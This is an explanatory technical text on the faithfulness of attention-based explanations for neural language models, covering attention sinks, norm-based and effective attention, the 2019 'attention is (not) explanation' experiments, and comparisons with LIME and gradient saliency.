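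If someone needs thousands of explanations, they can calculate the scores for some texts and train a network to predict the rest. Each new explanation then takes about one run of that network. Yang (2026) did this in *Beyond Surface Alignment* for classifiers of restaurant reviews and sentence pairs. The network learned well from 10 per cent of the training data. In a deletion test, its scores were more faithful than those of KernelSHAP with 200 samples, but less faithful than those of methods that need more computation.

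The network learns to reproduce the scores it was trained on, including their systematic errors. It may also fail on unusual texts, where an explanation is often most useful, and checking its scores there requires the model runs it was meant to avoid.

### When the model returns only text

Many commercial models are available only through an interface that returns text without probabilities, so LIME has to work with newly generated answers. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 calls per prompt for this version of LIME. Their own method uses 20,000 calls for training and none afterwards, so it needs fewer calls in total beyond 20 prompts.

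The method trains two networks on prompts and the language model's answers. The first learns to tell real prompt-answer pairs from mismatched ones, and so measures how well two pieces of text match. The second takes a prompt and one sentence of the answer, and learns to select the prompt sentences that match that sentence. It is trained to keep the selection short, and to choose sentences that fit the answer sentence well while the remaining ones fit it badly.

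To test the selections, Rezaee and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write short biographies from lists of facts. They then ran the model once with only the selected facts and once without them, and measured how much of the original sentence remained each time. The table shows the difference between the two runs, so a higher score means a better selection.

| Method | Logical entailment | Text similarity | Probability of the original sentence |
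|---|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching words between prompt and answer | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

Rezaee and colleagues treat entailment as the main measure because the other two reward overlapping words. On entailment, the trained networks did slightly worse than text-only LIME, while LIME with access to probabilities scored 0.149. On the other two measures, simple word matching did far better than the trained networks. The trained networks are not given the language model's response to the same prompt with a sentence removed, so they can learn which sentences usually go together, but not whether the model did something unusual on that prompt. Their training is also specific to one model and one kind of task.

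Lin and colleagues look for a small set of sentences from which the same model gives the same answer, instead of computing scores. Among other things, they use this to check names that a model extracted from long police records. Removing one sentence at a time from texts of about 9,000 tokens took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as the original question. Their method first narrows the text down quickly, for example by ranking passages by relevance, and then removes sentences until removing another would change the answer. Its cost is comparable to that of the original question.

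By contrast, when simply asked to name their evidence, three language models named sentences that reproduced the answer only 53 to 74 per cent of the time. A set of sentences that does reproduce the answer gives a reader something short to check. But if a document states a fact twice, the set may contain only one of the two sentences, even if the model used the other one when it read the whole document.

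## Why can a token receive high attention and have little influence?

An attention weight determines only what fraction of a token's vector an attention head passes on. The token's influence also depends on the size of that vector, which words the information in it came from, and what later layers do with the result.

### The weight multiplies a vector

With $f(x_j) = v_j W_O$ for the value vector of token $j$ after multiplication by the output matrix, a head's output for token $i$ becomes a sum with one vector per token:

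$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

Suppose one token has an attention weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 3. The first contributes a vector of length 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the second contributes a vector of length 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. An attention map would show the first token as four times as important as the second, although the second contributes more than seven times as much.

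*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposes comparing the lengths of the weighted vectors, $\lVert \alpha f(x) \rVert$, instead of the weights. The paper applies this *norm-based analysis* to the smaller version of BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. In the head where the length of $f(x)$ varied most, it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so tokens with equal weights could contribute very different amounts.

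The analysis also solved a puzzle about BERT's separator token, which marks the end of each passage. Earlier researchers had found that this token receives a remarkably large share of the attention, yet changing its weights hardly affected BERT's guesses for masked words. Kobayashi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of its vector:

| Token | Correlation of weight and length |
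|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Classification token | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

The more attention a separator token receives, the shorter its vector tends to be, so the high attention and the short vector largely cancel out. Ordinary words show almost no such relationship, but in BERT, common words tend to have shorter vectors than rare ones. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its average vector length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between its rarity and its average attention weight. An attention map can therefore highlight "the" as strongly as a rarer word that contributes much more.

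Researchers had used attention weights in German–English translation transformers to match words between the two languages, but the matches were noisy. Kobayashi and colleagues also obtained more accurate matches from the lengths of the weighted vectors.

A contribution's effect on the output depends on its direction as well as its length. A classifier calculates its log odds by taking the dot product of the final vector with a fixed direction. If that direction has length 1 and no later layer alters the contribution's effect, a contribution of length 0.6 can raise the log odds by 0.6, lower them by 0.6 or leave them unchanged, depending on where it points. Two long contributions can also cancel each other out.

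### Attention sinks

In text generators, the first token is usually a marker for the beginning of the text. It has no meaning of its own, but it often receives most of the attention. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, puts almost 80 per cent of its attention on this token in a typical prompt. Their detailed results instead count the heads that gave the first token an average weight above 0.8 over 170 prompts. In the 405B model, 78 per cent of the 16,128 heads did so, which by itself guarantees only about 63 per cent of the total attention. The share was 46 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter version and 73 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter version.

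*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named such tokens *attention sinks*. In its experiments, language models suddenly became much worse at predicting text when the stored key and value vectors of the first few tokens were discarded. Restoring the vectors fixed this, but so did replacing the original tokens with four line breaks, so the tokens' position evidently mattered more than their content.

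A widely discussed explanation, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), is that softmax forces a head to distribute all its attention even when no token is relevant. If the head puts nearly all the weight on a token with a tiny value vector, its output is close to zero and barely changes the current token's representation. Researchers call this a *no-op*, short for "no operation".

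Barbero and colleagues describe a head of this kind in Google's Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. In their example, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the first token had the shortest.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that a strong sink must have a short vector if the head's output is small. Suppose the sink receives at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the weight, no token's vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, and the output is no longer than $\delta$. The length of the sink's vector $v_s$ then satisfies

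$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

For example, if the sink gets 95 per cent of the weight, no vector is longer than 3, and the output is no longer than 0.1, then the sink's vector can't be longer than about 0.26.

For some tasks, softmax attention needs a sink. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, considers a model that must output the average of the tokens so far when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. A one-layer model that does this accurately must put nearly all its weight on the first token whenever there is no trigger. If it gave ordinary tokens substantial weight there, their value vectors would have to be almost zero to keep the output at zero, but then the model couldn't average them when the trigger appeared. ReLU attention, whose weights needn't sum to 1, can solve the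 task without a sink. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer and at one position.

Heads can also limit mixing without a sink, by having each token attend mainly to itself. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) finds that tokens often do this in pretrained transformers. This is consistent with Ran-Milo's theorem, because the theorem's task requires an output of zero, and a token that attends to itself still receives its own value vector.

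An attention head can be active on one text and inactive on another. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which switching off a head in Llama 2 7B changed the model's predictions on computer code but not on Wikipedia text. The paper uses value vectors and head outputs, as well as attention weights, to identify inactive heads.

### Why removing a sink does damage

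A sink can contribute almost nothing to the output and still affect it by reducing the weight on other tokens. In the example with two tokens, the sink has a weight of 0.8 and contributes a vector of length 0.08, while the other token contributes one of length 0.6. Without the sink, softmax would give all the weight to the other token, and its contribution would grow fivefold to 3.

Barbero and colleagues trained small language models with a start marker fixed in first position, then removed it. The average loss, which measures prediction error, rose from 2.69 to 7.56, so the typical probability the model gave the correct next token fell from about 1 in 15 to 1 in 1,900. Models trained without a fixed marker used whichever token came first as a sink, and they did equally well with or without a marker.

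Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks prevent tokens from mixing too much. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the vectors of other tokens changed much more if the start marker was missing. Gemma had learned to expect the marker, though, so part of this effect may come from the unfamiliar input. The models they trained on texts of different lengths provide better evidence. Longer texts allow more mixing, and models trained on them developed more sinks, while those trained on 128-token texts had hardly any.

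In a text generator, the first token can attend only to itself, so a start marker has the same vectors for every prompt. Because it contains no information about the prompt, high attention to it can't show that any word in the prompt was important. Deleting the marker can still change the output dramatically.

Leaving the first token out of an attention map and rescaling the other weights to add up to 1 can make the map appear to show a clear preference between words in a head that had almost no effect. For example, if the first token is a sink with a weight of 0.97 and two words have weights of 0.02 and 0.01, rescaling turns the words' weights into 0.67 and 0.33.

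*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) lets the start marker attend to the entire prompt at one layer, so that later tokens can read a summary of the prompt from it. This weakened the sink and shifted attention towards the prompt's other tokens. In four models that process both images and text, average accuracy was 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points higher than with the same step-by-step prompting alone. High attention to the marker could then reflect use of the prompt, but an attention map still wouldn't show which words in the summary mattered.

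### Sinks in images

Vision transformers divide a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that some patches develop unusually long vectors, mostly in background areas that contain little information. The models use these patches for internal computations. An attention map for a picture of a dog might therefore highlight empty sky.

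Darcet and colleagues added tokens, called *registers*, that don't correspond to any part of the picture. The long vectors disappeared from the patches and the attention maps became smoother. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) imitates the effect of registers without retraining the model, by editing the neurons that produce the long vectors.

Vision transformers also have sinks that aren't no-ops. Fesser and colleagues studied DINOv2, an image model from Meta, and found that sinks in early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, which fits the no-op explanation. In deeper layers, many sinks had value vectors of normal length, and the heads added nearly the same vector to every patch, which they call *broadcasting*.

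They tested the distinction by changing the model's computation. Setting a no-op sink's value vector to zero barely changed the final patch vectors, but blocking attention to the sink changed them a lot, because the weight then had to go to other tokens. For broadcasting sinks, both changes had large effects. But replacing a broadcasting sink's vector with one from another picture had a much smaller effect, so most of what these sinks broadcast was the same for every picture. Broadcasting sinks therefore influence the output but don't help explain why two pictures got different labels.

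In a version of DINOv2 with registers, Fesser and colleagues still found both kinds of sink, now mostly in the registers themselves. The maps look cleaner because the sinks have moved out of the image patches, but that doesn't mean the remaining weights measure importance.

### How sinks form

Several papers trace sinks to the size of certain vectors. In Llama 2 7B, *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that attention to the first token is low until around layer 2, then jumps just as that token's vector becomes much longer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) attributes such jumps to a few early feed-forward networks that greatly enlarge some entries of the vector. Normalisation then makes all vectors with these enlarged entries nearly identical, so their keys are almost the same for every prompt. A head whose queries match these keys will attend to the token regardless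 of the prompt's content.

In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) identify the parts of one small model that are involved in its attention sink. Normally, the first token received an average attention weight of 0.563 from tokens in the second half of the text. Erasing the first token's word embedding but keeping its positional embedding left the weight at 0.561. Replacing its positional embedding with the second token's reduced the weight to 0.017, so the sink depends on the token's position and not on the word.

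The sink in GPT-2 also depends on a constant that the model adds to every query. Without it, the sink's attention weight fell to 0.251. But many other models develop sinks without such a constant. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that sinks have no universal mechanism, and that methods for removing them may have to differ between architectures.

The change that leads to a sink can begin before the sink is visible in an attention map. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) compared prompts within the same model and layer and found that the overall pattern of the tokens' vectors changes about two to three layers before the sink appears. Altering this pattern weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in GPT-OSS.

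### Vectors that no longer stand for one word

If a model reads "The film was not good" and "film" receives high attention in layer 10, the vector for "film" may contain information about "not good". The word "not" may receive little attention in that layer because earlier layers have already copied its information into other tokens' vectors.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT on 408 inputs averaging 58 tokens each. They used gradients to calculate how strongly each vector responded to small changes in each input token, then converted the results into shares that add up to 100 per cent.

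| After layer | Median share of the vector's own token | Vectors to which another token contributed more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

Even after the last layer, the original token's median share was about six times what it would be if all 58 tokens contributed equally. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to turn each final vector back into its input embedding, then looked for the closest match among the tokens of the same text. This identified the correct token 93 per cent of the time. A vector can keep enough information to identify its original word while most of its content comes from other words. The label on an attention map then gives the correct position but is misleading about what the head reads there.

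Attention rollout is designed to account for how layers mix information between tokens, but it uses only the attention weights. It therefore counts an attention sink at its full weight in every layer, even when the sink's value vector is close to zero and adds little to the output.

*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) repeated common attention analyses and concluded that these analyses fail because tokens lose their identity in deeper layers. The researchers report that the similarity between a token's vector and its original embedding had "dropped substantially" by the middle layers. They also shuffled the token embeddings, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, and found that the maps still looked linguistically structured. If so, a map that looks meaningful is poor evidence that the model used the relations the map seems to show.

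The paper gives no figures for any of these attention tests, and all its tables concern a separate study of embeddings, so readers can't tell how much structure survived the shuffling or how the maps compared with the originals. Also, a drop in similarity to the original embedding doesn't show that a token's identity is lost. In Brunner and colleagues' experiment, directly comparing vectors with the input embeddings worked less and less well after layer 4, but the linear map still recovered nearly all the tokens.

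### Different weights with the same output

Brunner and colleagues also proved that a head's output often doesn't determine its attention weights. Take three tokens whose value vectors are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give an output of 2:

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 3 = 2$$

Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 also give 2. The second token would receive most of the attention in one map and little in the other, but every later step of the computation would be identical.

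When a text has at least two more tokens than a value vector has entries, infinitely many sets of positive attention weights that add up to 1 produce the same output, because there are more weights to choose than conditions they must satisfy. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so this applies to any text of 66 tokens or more.

Brunner and colleagues suggest using *effective attention*, which leaves out the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. If $T$ is the matrix whose rows are the vectors $f(x_j)$, any change $\tilde{a}$ to the weights for which $\tilde{a}T = 0$ leaves the output the same. Effective attention is the weights minus their projection onto the space of all such changes. A token with a vector of zero always gets an effective weight of zero. In BERT's middle layers, the high attention to the separator token disappeared under effective attention, which agrees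 with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that the separator contributes little.

However, effective attention doesn't show which tokens the head weighted most, because it depends only on the value vectors and the output. In the example with the values 1, 2 and 3, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. The third token ranks first, although the head may have given it a weight of only 0.1. The model did compute one set of weights from its queries and keys. The theorem shows only that some other weights would have given the same prediction, not that the same model would have produced them.

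### What later layers do with a contribution

Attention weights lack a sign and don't reflect what happens after the attention step. Lopardo and colleagues compared several explanation methods on one review. All of them rated "questionable" as highly important, but only LIME and the gradient times the embedding marked it as negative. The average and maximum of the attention weights both ranked "popular" first, which no other method did.

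They explain such differences with a simplified transformer that has a single attention layer, followed by a linear layer $W_\ell$ that produces the verdict. With one head, write $c_t = W_\ell v_t$ for the output the model would give if all its attention went to token $t$. The model's actual output is the weighted average

$$f = \sum_t \alpha_t c_t$$

and a positive number means a positive verdict. SLALOM, the surrogate with two scores per word, has the same form. With invented numbers for a three-word text, the weights and contributions might be:

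| Word | Weight $\alpha_t$ | $c_t$ | Contribution $\alpha_t c_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| popular | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| questionable | 0.3 | −4 | −1.2 |
| film | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The output is −1.1, a negative prediction that comes entirely from "questionable". An attention map would give "popular" the highest score and would also highlight "film", which contributes nothing.

Lopardo and colleagues derive the gradient of this model with respect to a token's embedding $e_t$. For one head, with $W_v$ and $W_k$ for the matrices that produce values and keys, $q$ for the classification token's query and $d$ for the number of entries in a key, it is

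$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\,(c_t - f)\, W_k^\top q$$

The first term is the effect of changing the token's value vector while the attention weights stay the same. The second is the effect of changing its key, which raises or lowers the attention the token receives. More attention to a token raises the output only if $c_t$ is higher than the current output $f$. With several heads, the gradient is the average over all heads.

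Taking the dot product with the embedding gives a single score per token. If $s_t$ is the token's attention score before softmax, the result is

$$e_t^\top \nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t c_t + \alpha_t s_t\,(c_t - f)$$

The attention weight appears in both terms, so gradient-based scores often correlate with attention. But the gradient also includes the value vector and the final layer, so a token with a large attention weight can get a negative score.

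For LIME, they derive an approximation for long texts without repeated words. In this version, LIME replaces a removed word with the unknown-word token, marked $h$ here. With many perturbations and a wide neighbourhood, the score for the word at position $t$ approaches

$$\beta_t \approx \frac{3}{2}\,\big(\alpha_t c_t - \alpha_{h,t}\, c_{h,t}\big)$$

The constant 3/2 affects the scale but not the ranking. LIME compares the word's contribution with that of the unknown-word token in the same place, so a word scores close to zero if the two contributions are similar. The score therefore depends on the replacement token, even in this very simple model. On a 99-token review, the formula closely predicted the scores from five LIME runs.

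If $c_t = 0$, as for "film", the attention weight drops out of LIME's formula. Lopardo and colleagues consider this an advantage over attention maps, because the final layer has eliminated the token's contribution. But the token can still influence the output by taking attention away from others. Without "film", the other two words would divide its share and the output would fall from −1.1 to about −1.4. The theorem behind the formula assumes that the attention to any single token becomes negligible as texts get longer, so it doesn't cover models with strong attention sinks.

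Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME provide more insight than attention weights, because the weights don't reflect later transformations or show whether a token counts for or against the prediction. Their model has no residual connections, feed-forward networks or further layers, and they warn that the formulas may not carry over to deeper transformers. Additional layers make the weights even harder to interpret, because a later head or feed-forward network can add a vector that cancels an earlier contribution, or turn it into evidence for the opposite prediction, without changing the earlier attention map.

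The formulas show that LIME and gradients depend on parts of the model that the attention weights leave out, but not that either method is faithful. An explanation based on attention can include those parts too. In the one-layer model, multiplying each attention weight by $W_\ell v_t$ gives the exact contribution $\alpha_t c_t$, the main term in both formulas.

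## What did experiments find about attention as an explanation?

Researchers were already presenting attention maps as explanations when three papers in 2019 tested whether the maps were faithful. They reached different conclusions, and all three used recurrent networks in their experiments, not transformers.

The typical model in this debate was a BiLSTM, which reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word, called a hidden state. A single attention layer then gives each hidden state a weight, and the classifier uses the weighted sum to make its prediction. The model has only one attention map, with one number per word, so researchers don't have to average hundreds of grids. But each hidden state can contain information from the whole text, as a token's vector can in the upper layers of a transformer.

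### Attention weights against other measures

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

"Attention is not Explanation" compared how attention weights and gradients rank words, using Kendall's $\tau$ (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones). In the BiLSTMs, the average correlation was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. The paper also compared attention with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when each word is removed, and found similar average correlations of 0.05 to 0.44. On almost every dataset, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, so noise from unimportant words can't fully explain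 attention's low correlations.

The correlations with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 in a simpler model that processes each word separately before taking the weighted average. In that model, each attention weight applies to a single word. Jain and Wallace suspect that attention maps of BiLSTMs mislead because they label each hidden state with one word, although all the words may have influenced it.

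To test the other property, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and recorded how much the output changed. In one film review, the word "waste" received much of the attention, and the model gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling typically changed that probability by only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. For this review, the search moved the attention to "was", and the output was still 0.01.

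A probability of 0.01 corresponds to log odds of about −4.6, so any hidden state that would produce −4.6 by itself can receive all the attention without changing the prediction. The hidden state for "was" may be one of these if the BiLSTM has spread the negative evidence over many hidden states.

Attention behaved more as expected in detecting diabetes from hospital discharge notes. For patients with diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the predictions a lot, and it was harder to find very different weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace suggest that this is because a few words are nearly decisive for a positive diagnosis.

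### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but disputed the experiments with altered weights. A trained component computes the weights, and the rest of the model has learned to work with it. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, so they did not show that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one. The average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and a yes-or-no classifier reduces them all to one number, which means that many different sets of weights will inevitably give the same result.

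They first checked whether the models needed attention at all by training versions that gave every word the same weight. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Task | Learned attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
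| News, business or world | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Newsgroups, baseball or hockey | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Attention made almost no difference on the last three tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news tasks from the later tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

Next, they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting weights. The attention maps hardly changed between models on the film-review sentences. But on notes from patients without diabetes, the maps varied so much, even between ordinary models, that the alternative maps Jain and Wallace found seem less remarkable.

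They then trained complete adversarial models to match the original model's predictions while keeping their attention weights far from the original ones. This worked on all four remaining tasks. The adversaries' F1 scores were within about 0.01 of the originals, and the average distance between the attention maps was 0.41 to 0.51, out of a maximum of 0.69. For the same change in predictions, these distances were smaller than those Jain and Wallace got by altering the weights by hand.

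A final test used attention weights to guide a small network that processes each word in isolation. The weights were fixed in advance, and the network learned only how to use the words.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
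| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The small network did better with the ordinary LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights aren't arbitrary. But this test has the same weakness as retraining after deletion, because weights can score well by marking words that are informative about the label, even if the LSTM didn't rely on those words. The weights can also reveal the LSTM's prediction. If the LSTM attends to "great" in mixed reviews it classifies as positive and to "dull" in those it classifies as negative, the small network can infer the prediction from the highlighted word alone.

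The adversarial weights were poor guides on every task except anaemia, which Wiegreffe and Pinter take as evidence that ordinary attention had learned something the adversarial attention had not. But the adversarial model for IMDb had an F1 score of 0.905, as good as the original model's, even though its attention weights were worse guides than uniform ones. A user therefore can't tell from a model's accuracy whether its attention map marks useful words.

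Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on the kind one wants, plausible or faithful. They agree that their adversarial models should make people cautious about treating attention as the one faithful account of a prediction.

### Erasing what the model attends to

Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test of attention in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They ignored everything before the attention layer and tested only whether the weights show which of the layer's own inputs matter. They erased an input by setting its weight to zero and rescaling the others to add up to 1, then ran the classifier again.

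Some of the models tested attend to whole sentences, and the texts usually had ten or fewer. Erasing the most attended sentence changed the decision in only about 9 to 14 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset, though this was usually still a larger effect than erasing a random sentence. The effect was small partly because several sentences in a text can carry the same information. In a question about sport, for example, several sentences may each be enough to identify the topic.

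They also erased inputs in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. For ten of the 16 models that mix information between words before the attention layer, ranking by gradients took fewer erasures than ranking by attention in more than half of the texts. The comparison favours gradients, since these estimate how lowering a weight affects the winning class, and the test lowers weights until that class loses. Even so, the attention ranking missed smaller sets of inputs whose removal was enough to change the decision.

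Models that mixed information across the whole text often kept their decision until most of the inputs were removed. Models that mixed only neighbouring words changed their decision sooner, and models without any mixing changed it soonest. Without mixing, attention did about as well as gradients, which agrees with Jain and Wallace's result for their averaging model.

Even without mixing, attention can give the most weight to an irrelevant part of the input. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) used artificial inputs with nine segments, only one of which determined the label. One small attention model classified every input correctly but gave the decisive segment the highest weight only about 67 per cent of the time. It attended to that segment for two of the three classes, but for the third it tended to attend to irrelevant segments, and the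 classifier recognised the class from the unusual mixture that resulted.

### What carries over to transformers

In a BiLSTM, the recurrent layers have already combined information from the words, so the classifier can often do without attention. In a transformer, attention is the only component that moves information between tokens. Serrano and Smith warned that self-attention might behave differently from the attention they had tested.

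In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) argued that the type of task matters too. Recurrent models that classified a single text lost about half a percentage point of accuracy on average when trained with uniform attention. Models that compared two texts lost far more, with accuracy falling from 75.7 to about 34 per cent on SNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Vashishth and colleagues concluded that attention does reflect a model's reasoning in tasks with two texts.

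The size of that drop follows from the model's design. The second sentence affects the classifier's input only through the attention weights on the first. With uniform weights, the classifier receives no information about the second sentence, so its accuracy falls to about a third, the chance level for three labels. The result shows that the model needs attention, but not that the most attended word is the most important one. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, attention agreed no better with gradients when the model answered questions about a text, with average correlations of only 0.17 to 0.30.

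Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled attention weights in BERT and in a translation transformer. Performance dropped substantially on every type of task, including classifying single texts. Transformers therefore depend on their attention weights much more than the recurrent classifiers did, so Jain and Wallace's shuffling result doesn't directly apply to them, but their concern about mixed hidden states does, because each transformer layer mixes information from different tokens again.

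### Evidence for or against the prediction

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured how often attention maps mislead because their weights are never negative. The test removes the input part with the largest score, ignoring its sign, and checks how the model's confidence in its original prediction changes. The explanation violates faithfulness if confidence rises after removing a part with a positive score, or falls after removing one with a negative score.

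The three-word review from the discussion of attention's formulas contains such a violation. The model is 75 per cent confident that the review is negative, and "popular" gets the most attention. Removing "popular" and rescaling the other weights raises that confidence to 92 per cent, so the word with the most attention was evidence against the verdict.

In two models that answer questions about pictures, one of them the transformer LXMERT, raw attention failed the test about 40 per cent of the time. The rate would be 50 per cent if the most attended part were equally likely to support or oppose the prediction. Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the token's vector didn't help much, because lengths, like attention weights, are never negative. Multiplying the weight by its gradient, which can be negative, reduced failures from 40 to 6 per cent on one set of picture questions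 and from 31 to 2 per cent on restaurant reviews.

The test considers only signs, so a change of 0.001 in the wrong direction counts as much as a change of 0.5. It also relies on removing parts of the input, although Liu and colleagues average over three ways of doing so. One of these sets the attention to the removed part to zero, and the gradient of an attention weight is well suited to predicting the effect of that change. The text experiments used recurrent and convolutional networks, so the evidence on transformers comes only from experiments with questions about pictures.

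### Why not use saliency methods?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would repair attention maps when other methods already serve the same purpose. In most papers in the debate, the goal was to show a model's developers which input words mattered for a prediction. Saliency methods, such as gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and leaving out words, are designed for that. They usually cover the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle. Computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass, so convenience is not a reason to prefer attention. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by its agreement with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves.

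Their argument is about what the methods are meant to measure, and they concede that saliency methods can be unreliable too. *ICE* (2026) found such unreliability in seven language models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. It measured how often attention and gradient explanations did better than random ones when words were deleted from English texts. In 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method, the explanations beat random ones less than half the time. Most of these failures involved gradients, which often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence.

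Attention did better than chance in most of the cases *ICE* lists, but inconsistently. On film reviews, its win rate ranged from 44 per cent for GPT-2 to 95 per cent for the Qwen model. On sentence pairs, it was above 60 per cent for all seven models, which fits Vashishth and colleagues' view that attention is more informative when a task involves two texts. In one comparison of three models, agreement with human annotations had almost no correlation with faithfulness, so a developer couldn't have identified the faithful explanations by how plausible they looked.

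### Efficient attention

Brunner and colleagues' proof that many sets of attention weights can give the same head output seemed to support Jain and Wallace. Their remedy, effective attention, removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, but the result can contain negative numbers and needn't add up to 1. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, proposed *efficient attention*, which keeps the sum at 1. It removes only changes $\tilde{a}$ to the weights that satisfy two conditions:

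$$\tilde{a}\,T = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \tilde{a}_j = 0$$

Effective attention uses only the first condition, with the same matrix $T$. All sets of weights with the same sum and the same head output have the same efficient attention. Naim and Asher argue that this makes attention a suitable basis for faithful explanations.

They also claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative, but this is false. For example, if three tokens have values of 0, 1 and 10 and attention weights of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, their efficient attention weights are about −0.038, 0.063 and 0.975. These add up to 1 and give the same output as the original weights, 9.81, but they can't be read as shares of attention because one is negative.

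Unique scores also aren't necessarily informative. In the earlier example with values of 1, 2 and 3, efficient attention gives each token a third of the weight, although the head may have given the second token 80 per cent. Naim and Asher report that efficient weights were fairly uniform in their experiments, and they suggest that this is why uniform attention performed so well for Wiegreffe and Pinter. A reader can't tell from nearly equal scores which words mattered. Naim and Asher's experiments also used the older recurrent architecture, and they left tests on modern transformers to later work.

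### Attention when a language model fails

Newer studies have looked at text generators. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) examined why Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, often uses a word it has been told to avoid. For example, when asked for the capital of France in one word but told not to use "Paris", it may still answer "Paris". A possible explanation is that the model attends to the forbidden word but not to the "Do not" in the instruction.

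The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90 per cent of 624 failures, but also in 93 per cent of 1,876 successes, so this pattern is not a good explanation of the failures. Among prompts where the model strongly favoured the forbidden word to begin with, that word received an average attention weight of 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and "Do not" received 0.006 in both. The first version of Rana's paper didn't check how often its signs of failure also appeared in successes. Without that check, the attention pattern would look like a good explanation.

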